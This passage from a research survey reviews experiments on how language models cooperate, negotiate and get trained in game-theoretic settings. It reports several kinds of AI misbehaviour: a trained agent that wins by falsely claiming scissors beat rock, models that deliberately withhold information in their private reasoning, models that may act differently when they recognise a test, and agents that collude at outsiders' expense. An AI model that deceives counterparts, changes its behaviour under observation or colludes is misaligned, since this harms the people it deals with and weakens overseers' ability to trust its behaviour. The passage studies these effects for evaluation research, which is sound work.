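Smith and colleagues tested each agent in two ways. In *resident* mode, copies of the agent formed the majority, with a few outsiders among them. This can show whether a cooperative group withstands selfish newcomers. In *visitor* mode, the agent joined a majority of strangers and had to work out how they cooperated. Some strangers were stubborn, some were naive altruists, and some cooperated only if others did.

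The researchers scaled each score between the lowest and highest possible in that scenario. They ranked the agents using Elo ratings, a method from chess that compares competitors in pairs. The average score was 0.43. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent".

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored lower in settings that required them to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements reduced the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, and the worst agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

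This second weakness resembles GPT-4's failure to organise resistance in Welfare Diplomacy. In both cases, agents that could cooperate with willing partners struggled with unwilling ones. But five settings are too few to separate one skill from another. Four had the persuasion label and the exception was haggling, so persuasion may seem hard only because haggling is easier than the rest.

The free-form stories are closer to ordinary social life than a table of payoffs is, but they add another source of error, because an agent can fail when the game master misunderstands it. Every team also had to use Gemma 2, a small model from 2024 with 9 billion parameters, which sometimes lost track of its goal or produced irrelevant text. Requiring this model made the contest fair to teams with little money, but it is unclear how much of the weakness in persuasion came from the model rather than from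 the agents built on it. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests that they had tuned the agents too closely to familiar partners and situations.

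## Training language models on zero-sum and general-sum negotiation

Most of the language models described so far had no special training in the games they played. Researchers can also use games to train models, usually through reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earned high rewards more likely. Mukobi and colleagues asked for a game that, when used for training, would improve cooperation more than cheating.

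The claim that general-sum games give models a stronger incentive to learn cooperation assumes that cooperating increases a model's payoff and that models learn to cooperate during training. We can check the first assumption from the game's payoffs, but the second depends on how the models learn.

### When cooperation pays

When a model plays a zero-sum game against itself, the two copies' average reward is fixed, so training can only reinforce behavior that helps one copy beat the other. In a general-sum game, the average can rise, so training can also reinforce behavior that helps both.

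Even when both players would gain from cooperating, each can do better by defecting, as in the single-round prisoner's dilemma. Repeating the game helps only if the partner reciprocates, and when two models learn together, neither reciprocates at the start.

### Independent learners often miss it

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. The researchers labelled the actions A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

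Each player learned to raise its own reward and treated the other's behaviour as fixed, like the simpler learners that Hughes and colleagues studied. The models' average score began above one point a round, the score for mutual defection, and gradually fell to that level by the end of training. A known last round can also undermine cooperation, but Piche and colleagues found no difference when they randomised the length of the games.

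The Stag Hunt shows the gap between the two parts of the claim more clearly, because neither hunter gains by abandoning a joint hunt. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small Gemma 2 models on a repeated version. In nine runs out of ten, both players settled on hunting hare, the worse of the two equilibria. Hare is the safe choice while a partner is still unpredictable, which may be why the models learned it first. The models chose each move with a single word and no reasoning, so a model that reasoned first might do better.

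### Advantage Alignment, step by step

*Opponent shaping* is a family of training methods that take into account how a player's behaviour affects what the other player does or learns. Piche and colleagues adapted one of them, Advantage Alignment, to language models. It works as follows:

1. The models play a group of games that share the same random events, such as the cards dealt.
2. For each round, the algorithm adds up a player's rewards from then on, giving later rewards less weight, and subtracts the average for the other games in the group. The result is the player's *advantage*, which is positive if things went better than usual.
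3. It multiplies the partner's advantage in the current round by a weighted sum of the player's own advantages in earlier rounds.
4. It adds this product to the player's own current advantage. The total determines how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages the player's current move.

Write A_t for the player's advantage in round t and B_t for the partner's. The total is

C_t = A_t + βγB_t(γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …),

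where γ is the discount for time and β sets the strength of the extra term. If β is zero, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose a move lowers the player's return by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the player's only earlier advantage was +2, in the previous round, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 2.43. Adding the −1 gives a total of +1.43, so the player learns to make the move even though it lowers its own return. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −3.43 and the player learns to avoid the move.

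| Effect of the extra term | Move helps the partner | Move hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier rounds went well** | Encourages it | Discourages it |
| **Earlier rounds went badly** | Discourages it | Encourages it |

The training algorithm pushes the model towards tit-for-tat, in which a player returns good treatment and punishes bad. The algorithm needs both players' rewards during training, but the finished model does not.

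### Results against cooperators and exploiters

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, models trained this way cooperated with copies of themselves and with a program that always cooperated. They lost only the first round against a program that always defected.

A harder test was Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then secretly claim coins. If their claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Both players see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

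Players average 50 points each if they honestly reveal their hands and give all the coins to whoever values them more, and 27.5 if both always claim everything. Piche and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment with two kinds of ordinary reinforcement learning, one rewarding each player for its own points and the other rewarding both for their combined points.

| First player's training | Second player's training | First player's points | Second player's points |
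|---|---|---|---|
| **Own points** | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Combined points** | Combined points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Combined points** | Own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Combined points | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Rewarding players for their combined points produced nearly perfect cooperation between similar players, but a selfish player could easily exploit them. GPT-4 was also easy to exploit in Welfare Diplomacy. Players trained with Advantage Alignment achieved somewhat lower welfare but were much harder to exploit. They also exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent, which reduced the pair's total from about 100 points to 82.

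Piche and colleagues trained the model eight times, and the average of 41.6 includes two failed runs that ended in constant defection. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

The researchers then trained new agents, each to beat one fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to profit after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS accepted this. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, another new agent learned to cooperate because that earned it the most. This is a tougher test than the fixed exploiter in Welfare Diplomacy, because each new agent could adapt to its opponent.

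The successes all come from one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. All three runs using the same settings on Olmo 3 broke down and produced malformed text. The games also had only two players. In a larger game, a rule that teaches reciprocity could lead two players to reciprocate at everyone else's expense.

### Shaping a partner that is still learning

Garcia Segura and colleagues used a different form of opponent shaping. One player, the shaper, plays the same learner in five successive games of 20 rounds. The learner adjusts its behaviour after each game, while the shaper adjusts only after all five, so the shaper's reward reflects how its play changed the learner.

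In the Stag Hunt, this solved the coordination problem, and both players averaged 3.96 points a round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10. Together they scored about twice as much as they would have if both had defected, but the learner scored far less than the one point a round it would have got that way. A rising total reward during training is therefore poor evidence that both players are benefiting.

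When the researchers changed the shaper's reward to make mutual cooperation its best outcome, the players cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma too. The method favored neither helping the partner nor exploiting it.

Shaping also worked in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The shaper averaged 0.99 and the learner −0.99. The learner could have guaranteed an average of zero by choosing at random, so the shaper's gain depended on the learner playing poorly.

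### Rewarding only the seller

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Gemma 4, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, as sellers. In each negotiation, a seller and a buyer had up to 12 rounds to agree on a contract with seven to ten terms. Their interests were opposed on some terms, such as price. On others, each had its own preferred option, so a good contract could benefit both.

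The algorithm rewarded the seller for the contract's value to it and penalised it for failing to reach a deal. The buyers were fixed models. The sellers trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the researchers then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

The next table compares trained sellers with untrained ones in negotiations where both made a deal. Each party's value runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and joint welfare is the sum of the two parties' values.

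| Seller size | Seller's gain on opposed terms | Seller's gain on other terms | Change for buyer | Change in joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2.3 billion** | +0.010 | +0.015 | −0.013 | +0.011 |
| **4.5 billion** | +0.006 | +0.018 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| **12 billion** | +0.049 | +0.016 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| **31 billion** | +0.062 | +0.016 | −0.072 | +0.005 |

The two largest sellers gained the most, and about nine-tenths of their gain came from the buyer's share. Only the 4.5-billion-parameter seller's change in joint welfare was clearly different from zero.

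The buyer's loss is a better measure of how much the seller took from the buyer than the seller's gain on opposed terms, because the seller can gain on those terms without leaving the buyer worse off. If price matters more to the seller and the delivery date matters more to the buyer, both can gain by trading one for the other, even though they want opposite things on each.

These sellers were in a general-sum game, but their reward did not depend on the buyer's payoff or satisfaction. A point taken from the buyer counted as much as a point created by a better contract, and the buyer could not learn to resist. Under these conditions, a seller has no reason to prefer joint gains to taking a larger share.

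Training can still produce joint gains as a by-product. When Tabacof and Joglekar tripled the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the buyer lost about half as much as the larger sellers gained. Joint welfare rose by 0.035 for the 12-billion-parameter seller and 0.042 for the 31-billion-parameter one. At ten times the original rate, the smallest seller gained 0.105 and the buyers lost the same amount. Its overall improvement came mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, a model related to the buyers it had trained against, so it may have learned their particular weaknesses.

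The researchers trained each seller once per setting and chose this breakdown after seeing the main results, so the differences between sizes and learning rates are tentative. They also did not train a seller on joint welfare, which would have shown how much of the transfer came from rewarding only one side.

### When a deal makes both sides worse off

In the seller study, even the worst contract earned the seller more reward than no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, includes cases where the right outcome is no deal. A buyer and a seller haggle over one item without knowing each other's limit. If the item is worth $80 to the buyer and $100 to the seller, no price benefits both, and each loses $10 if they trade at $90.

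Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains from trade but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored the number of deals but reduced the models' share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

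Their tournament of five leading models is also evidence against treating a high deal rate as a sign of a cooperative attitude. The most successful model opened aggressively, then conceded gradually, and had both the largest share of the gains and the highest deal rate. Models that conceded quickly did badly on both measures as buyers.

### Does zero-sum training make models less cooperative?

Developers already use zero-sum games to train reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) has a model play games such as poker against itself, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes similar work with games about images. If such training also made models less cooperative, developers would have a reason to prefer general-sum games.

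In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different games. The copy trained on noughts and crosses, a zero-sum game, also got better at a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Training on a competitive game can therefore improve skills that cooperation needs, such as planning over several turns. When the models worked in groups on maths and science questions, those trained on competitive games did best in a debate format, and the one trained on Hanabi did best in a collaborative format. These tests measured skill, so they don't show whether a model would keep a promise or exploit a partner. The games also differed in much more than their payoffs.

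Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, came closer to a matched comparison. Two players negotiate over books, hats and balls, which each values differently, and get nothing if they fail to agree. If their items are worth X and Y, the first player's reward is

X + λY,

and the second player's is Y + λX. The game is purely cooperative when λ is 1 and zero-sum when λ is −1. When λ is 0, each player cares only about its own items.

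The researchers trained GPT-3.5 separately on each version. After every 500 games the model played against itself, they trained it further on the conversations that had earned above-average rewards. With human partners, its average score rose from 4.6 to 11.6 in the cooperative version and from 0.8 to 4.9 when λ was 0. Most of the improvement came from reaching valid agreements more often, and the models showed little sign of learning better negotiating tactics.

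In the zero-sum version, GPT-3.5 reached more agreements with itself after training but did not improve against GPT-4. A deal that gives one player a positive reward gives the other a negative one, and either can get zero by refusing it, so good players have little reason to agree. High-scoring games were so rare that the researchers also trained on agreements worth zero, which means the training differed from the other versions in more than the value of λ.

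Liao and colleagues tested the models only in the game they had trained on. No study appears to have trained the same model on matched zero-sum and general-sum versions of a game and then compared the resulting models in other settings. Researchers could do this by changing only λ, then testing both models in an unfamiliar social dilemma with cooperators and exploiters. They would also need to check that both models followed the rules equally well, since a model could look more cooperative merely because it had learned to submit valid proposals.

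## What a cooperative result does and does not show

A high score in a cooperation game does little by itself to show whether a model is able to cooperate, responds to incentives or is inclined to cooperate. It also does little to show whether the model would cooperate with strangers or outside the game. Researchers can test each of these possibilities by changing the game.

### Ability and willingness

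Mukobi and colleagues designed Welfare Diplomacy to measure cooperative capabilities. They say the game could also help measure "dispositions", such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, which they treat as separate. But a player's score depends on both, so a low score could come from a model that can cooperate but decides not to, or from one that is willing but doesn't know how.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated the two with a game in which ten copies of a model complete tasks. Each task requires four pieces of information scattered among the group, and a copy can ask the others for whatever it lacks. The sender neither gains nor loses anything by sending information. Every copy is prompted to maximise the group's total revenue.

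The researchers then had a program handle either the requests or the answers. The models mainly have to answer when the program makes all the requests, and only have to ask and submit finished tasks when it gives all the answers. The results below are percentages of what a program achieved with perfect play.

| | Normal play | Program asks | Program answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
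| **o3** | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 both did badly in normal play, but for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash was poor at asking for information and finishing tasks. o3 was good at both when the program supplied the answers, but it often failed to send the other players what they needed.

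The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. In normal play it answered 94.6 per cent of requests, yet its output fell by two-thirds when the program made the requests. The program asks every holder of every missing piece in each round, so this condition may also test how well a model handles many requests at once. Still, in the models' private reasoning, Yadav and colleagues found deliberate decisions to withhold information. A small payment for each truthful answer also improved sharing among the models that had withheld, which suggests that they were already able to share.

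A high score is better evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. But a high score may not require much ability, which researchers can check by testing a simple program on the same task.

### Responding to incentives

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models cooperate because the situation calls for it. In the game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their remaining units with probability p.

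If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). That average is 36 units when the risk p is 10 per cent, 20 when it is 50 per cent and 4 when it is 90 per cent. For players who care about their average payoff, the group therefore does best to contribute nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent and to collect exactly 120 units when it is higher.

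Equal shares are also a Nash equilibrium when the risk is at least one half, because a player who gave nothing would make the group miss the target and would keep 40(1 − p) on average, which is at most 20. Everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every risk below certainty, since one player cannot raise 120 units alone. Cooperation is therefore possible at high risk but not guaranteed, as in the simplified version of Welfare Diplomacy.

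Five models played against copies of themselves at 11 levels of risk. Four of them gave almost the same amount, roughly the equal share, at every risk above zero. But in the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 90 per cent and in none at 10 per cent.

Success rates alone would have been misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's players finished with 20 units on average and Grok's with 5, because Grok's players kept contributing after reaching the target. At a low risk of 10 per cent, reaching the target was also the wrong result, since Gemini's players kept 20 units each when they could have averaged 36.

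A steady contribution could still be a sensible response to risk. A player who badly wants to avoid ending with nothing may prefer a certain 20 units to a 90 per cent chance of 40. But this does not explain why four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero, since contributing then costs the player money and helps nobody.

One possible reason was the prompt, which said that the group "must" reach the target and never stated the player's own goal. Huynh and colleagues therefore tried neutral wording, then added an opening saying that nothing mattered except the player's own final cash. The table gives the average contribution per player out of 40 units.

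| | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

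Neutral wording made little difference, but stating the goal nearly ended the pointless contributions by Claude and Gemini. Those two models then distinguished some risk from none, but not a small risk from a large one. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a low amount at low risk to the equal share at high risk.

The researchers also asked the models, in separate requests, whether contributing or keeping everything would pay more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but kept contributing the same amount. A correct answer to a question about strategy is therefore weak evidence of how a model will play.

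### Responding to partners

Huynh and colleagues next had one model play with five simple programs whose behaviour was fixed in advance, so they could calculate the model's best response exactly. The model cannot reach the target alone if the programs never contribute, and its help is not needed if they always give 4 units. It should keep all its money in both cases, but none of the five models ever did.

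A model that doesn't know its partners are programs might reasonably contribute at first to find out how they behave, so the clearest evidence comes from rounds after the outcome can no longer change. With five partners that always gave 4, the pool was full after five or six rounds. After that, Grok 4.20 contributed another 16.2 units on average and Qwen3-235B another 8.1, while the other three models almost stopped. Some of this waste may come from arithmetic errors, since players had to add up the pool themselves.

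Four of the models adjusted to their partners, but hardly at all to the risk. Risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 per cent of the variation in their contributions, compared with half for a player who always chose the best response. Models played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 the best response happened to be the equal share.

These tests can show that a model's play does not follow the incentives, but they don't explain why. The models may treat an equal split as the obvious answer, or their training may have taught them to do their part unless told otherwise. Huynh and colleagues tried only one statement of the goal, a selfish one. If they had also told models to maximise the group's total, they could have checked whether the models follow whatever goal they receive. The study covers a single game, played in English ten times per condition.

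### What the model is trying to do

The points are only part of a prompt, and a model may respond just as much to the story or the names of the actions. Even a model that pursues the points may cooperate only because it expects something in return.

The last round can reveal this second motive, because nobody can reward or punish the players afterwards. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran ten-round games in which the models knew the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent of the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth.

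Gemini seems to have cooperated to build its reputation. Claude's behaviour is more consistent with a lasting inclination to cooperate, but Affonso notes that Claude may not have worked out that cooperation no longer benefited it. To distinguish between these two explanations of Claude's behaviour, researchers could first ask the model what would earn it the most points in the last round, as Huynh and colleagues did for their game.

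Some cooperation depends on what the actions are called. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had older open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect" and the models answered without reasoning, three of the four cooperated in every round with copies of themselves. This constant cooperation disappeared with neutral names, although the payoffs were the same. Reasoning before each move also made the largest Llama model defect almost every time.

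Other changes that should not matter have had similar effects:

- Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.
- Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged, like a switch from pounds to pence. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), it still changed how often five commercial models cooperated.
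- When the prompt changed from English to Vietnamese in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models that had done well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma often did worse, and those that had done badly often did better.

Most such changes made little difference in Bin Tareaf's tests. Changing only how the same information was presented affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by giving the model a selfish persona, affected it in 56 of 111. A researcher who uses only one version of the prompt cannot tell whether the result is sensitive to such changes. Running several versions and reporting the spread of results would help, though no one can test every version.

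### Familiar games and recognisable tests

A model may also repeat what it has read about a famous experiment. Bin Tareaf tested this with an altered version of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of 100 points. Normally, both get nothing if the second player rejects the offer. In the altered version, the second player gets 40 points for rejecting, so a second player who wants the most points should reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it.

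Twelve small open models received a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only the one model with special training in reasoning switched from rejecting to accepting at the right offer. Two others moved their cut-off in the wrong direction when the payoffs changed. Changing the payoffs so that the well-known answer is wrong is a better check than changing the story, because a model that has only memorised that answer will lose points.

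A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is a different problem from recognising the game. It might then behave well because it thinks researchers are watching, or selfishly because it thinks an experiment has no real consequences. Huynh and colleagues told the model in their goal statement that it was in a paid experiment, so the drop in contributions at zero risk could have come partly from the word "experiment" and not only from the goal. A version that mentioned the experiment but left out the goal would separate the two effects.

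Bin Tareaf asked the models to name each game from its instructions and, in other runs, told them the name. This measures whether a model knows the game, but a model could suspect it is being tested without recognizing the game. Researchers could compare two tasks with identical payoffs, one written as an experiment and the other as ordinary office work. But if the model behaved the same in both, it might have recognized the office task as a test too.

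### Playing with strangers

A model that plays with copies of itself has partners with the same habits, so its success may not carry over to groups that include other models. In Huynh and colleagues' experiments, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each contributed 2 units in every round and always reached the target of 120. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed for nine rounds and then gave nothing in the last. In those games, the five Gemini players contributed 100 units and Qwen 18, which left the pool 2 units short.

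Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 coped with the same newcomer because they contributed more than they needed to. The excess was wasteful when they played among themselves, but it gave them a margin for error that the more efficient Gemini players lacked.

Copies of a model can also seem to negotiate when they just share a bias. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents meet in pairs and try to settle on a common name from a list of ten. They apparently agreed without negotiating, because they all saw the list in the same order and tended to prefer the same names. When each agent saw the names in a different order, seven of the eight models still agreed reliably but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long.

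Cooperating less with an unfamiliar partner isn't always a failure. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that large models that always cooperated with each other stopped cooperating when paired with a small Llama model that nearly always defected. A player who retaliates should do this, but GPT-4 failed to do it against invaders in Welfare Diplomacy. Affonso tested retaliation by pairing models with a range of fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent), so an opponent could get more cooperation from it by defecting.

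Mixed teams do not always do badly. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini with copies of the weaker o4-mini in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. These teams scored between what each model scored when playing with copies of itself, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary. Hanabi players share the same goal, so an unfamiliar partner may misunderstand a hint but has no reason to exploit it.

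The partners a model is paired with can also affect which models people keep using. Within a group in the collective-risk game, a player who contributes less finishes with more on average, unless the catastrophe is certain and the group misses the target. If the risk is 90 per cent and a group misses the target because Qwen skips a contribution, Qwen averages 2.2 units and each Gemini player averages 2. Qwen looks better, although a group of six Gemini players would have finished with 20 units each.

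Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copied whoever earned more. In a population of six, Qwen tended to take over. At 90 per cent risk, groups chosen this way reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk, because some groups contained only Gemini players and did very well. Users who keep whichever agent earned the most in a single group may therefore end up with agents that make groups fail.

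Testing a model with many different partners, as the Concordia contest did, makes its score a better guide to how it will do with new ones. But the partners are still only a sample, and they don't include people, who have habits that models lack. In Cooperate to Compete, for instance, O'Neill and colleagues found that people preferred simpler deals than the models did.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

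Agents can cooperate with their partners while harming everyone else. Mukobi and colleagues call this collusion, as opposed to global cooperation. But even cooperation among all the players can be collusive, because a game may leave out some of the people affected. In the traveler's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two sellers count as cooperating when both keep their prices high, even though their customers, who are not players in the game, would pay less if the sellers competed.

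Affonso cites earlier research in which simple pricing programs learned to collude without instructions to do so. Such collusion would count as a success on a test that measured only cooperation.

Researchers can fix part of this by giving the outsiders payoffs, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for their passive player. They could then compare a version of the game in which cooperation does not harm the outsiders with one in which it does. A model that cooperated equally in both would be a reliable partner but show no concern for anyone outside the partnership. This test works only when researchers know who the outsiders are, and outside a game the harm may reach people nobody thought to include.

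### From one game to another

We can check whether a result holds in a similar game before asking whether it would hold in real life. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi et al., 2024) presents a benchmark built from scoreable games, which people use to teach negotiation. Six parties negotiate over five issues in a building project. Each has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds of proposals, one party proposes a final deal, which succeeds if at least five parties can accept it, including the two with a veto.

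Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, identified three claims in the original work: that the games allow an objective comparison of models' negotiating skill, that they are diverse and easy to adjust, and that models told to be greedy or hostile behave that way and harm the group. To test the first claim, they ran three models on all five original games, 20 times each. They also wrote a simple program in which each party adjusts the latest proposal just enough to reach its own minimum. The table gives the percentage of successful deals.

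| | Base game | Base game, reworded | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 55 | 55 | 35 | 15 | 55 |
| **Mistral-Small** | 80 | 60 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 85 | 95 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| **Simple program** | 63 | – | 79 | 68 | 83 |

Mistral-Small nearly matched the best model in the base game, came first among the models in Game 2 and failed every time in Game 3. With 20 runs per game, chance could explain its lead in Game 2, but not plausibly its fall from 16 successes to none. Testing Mistral on only one game would have led to a different conclusion depending on the game. The simple program shows that a party can do well in these games without persuading anyone.

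Details of the prompt mattered too. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried 16 versions that left out different parts of the instructions, and GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5 to 65 per cent. They warn that the choice of prompt could reverse a comparison between models, though in their own results Qwen beat GPT-4o mini with every version.

The other two claims held up only in part. The games were easy to adjust, but all five, and ten more that the researchers generated with the original prompt, were about construction projects. Greedy models got more for themselves, and Qwen's success rate fell from 85 to 15 per cent when every party was greedy. But when only one party without a veto was greedy, both Qwen and GPT-4o mini reached more deals than before.

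Testing models on more games would show how widely a ranking holds, but not why a model fails in some games. Every party in the scoreable games is a language model, so any of them may have caused a bad result.

### Partners whose secrets the researchers know

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with TERMS-Bench. The model negotiates a price with a simulated buyer or seller that has a secret price limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The researchers know all three and the rules the simulated party follows. Every model faces the same 1,800 situations, so differences in results come from the models. In some situations, no price suits both sides, and the model should walk away.

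Nearly all of the 13 models reached a deal almost every time one was possible, but the deals varied considerably in value. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed in 99.9 per cent of these cases and captured 52 per cent of the available gain. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed slightly less often and captured 69 per cent.

To find out where a model loses value, Zhang and colleagues repeated negotiations with extra information. They first gave the model the correct probabilities for the other side's hidden traits, then the traits themselves, and compared its results with those of a program that plays almost perfectly against the simulator. For Claude Opus 4.6, the probabilities closed 18 per cent of the gap between the model and the program, and the traits closed another 53 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent came from using the information badly. For GPT-4o-mini, 98 per cent of the gap remained even with the traits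 provided, so its main problem was deciding what to do.

Every model also did worse when the other side's messages contained honest hints about its stance. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

This method makes failures much easier to explain, but the score only measures how well a model bargains for itself over price. To test cooperation in the same way, researchers could give the simulated party hidden preferences over several terms, such as price and delivery date, and measure how much both sides gain. They would still need other tests of whether a model keeps its agreements, because the benchmark ends when the parties agree.

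### Outside the game

Zhang and colleagues also ran a more realistic version, using price histories for 831 products sold on Amazon. The 11 models they tested ranked nearly the same as before, with a correlation of 0.90. This is encouraging evidence that results can hold in a different setting. However, only the products and prices were real. The simulated party followed the same rules as before, and nobody had to pay or deliver anything.

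People in real negotiations also remember how the other side treated them and can refuse to deal with it again. Affonso acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the models' behaviour in his games carries over to conversations with real money at stake. Researchers could begin by having the models negotiate small purchases for volunteers. They would record what both sides gained and whether each kept its word, then check whether the models that cooperated most in the games also cooperated most in these purchases.

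The results of even a successful trial would apply only to the models tested. In Affonso's games, the cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent in version 2.0 to 56.8 per cent in version 3, while that of OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. A company that replaces a model with its successor would therefore have to run the tests again.
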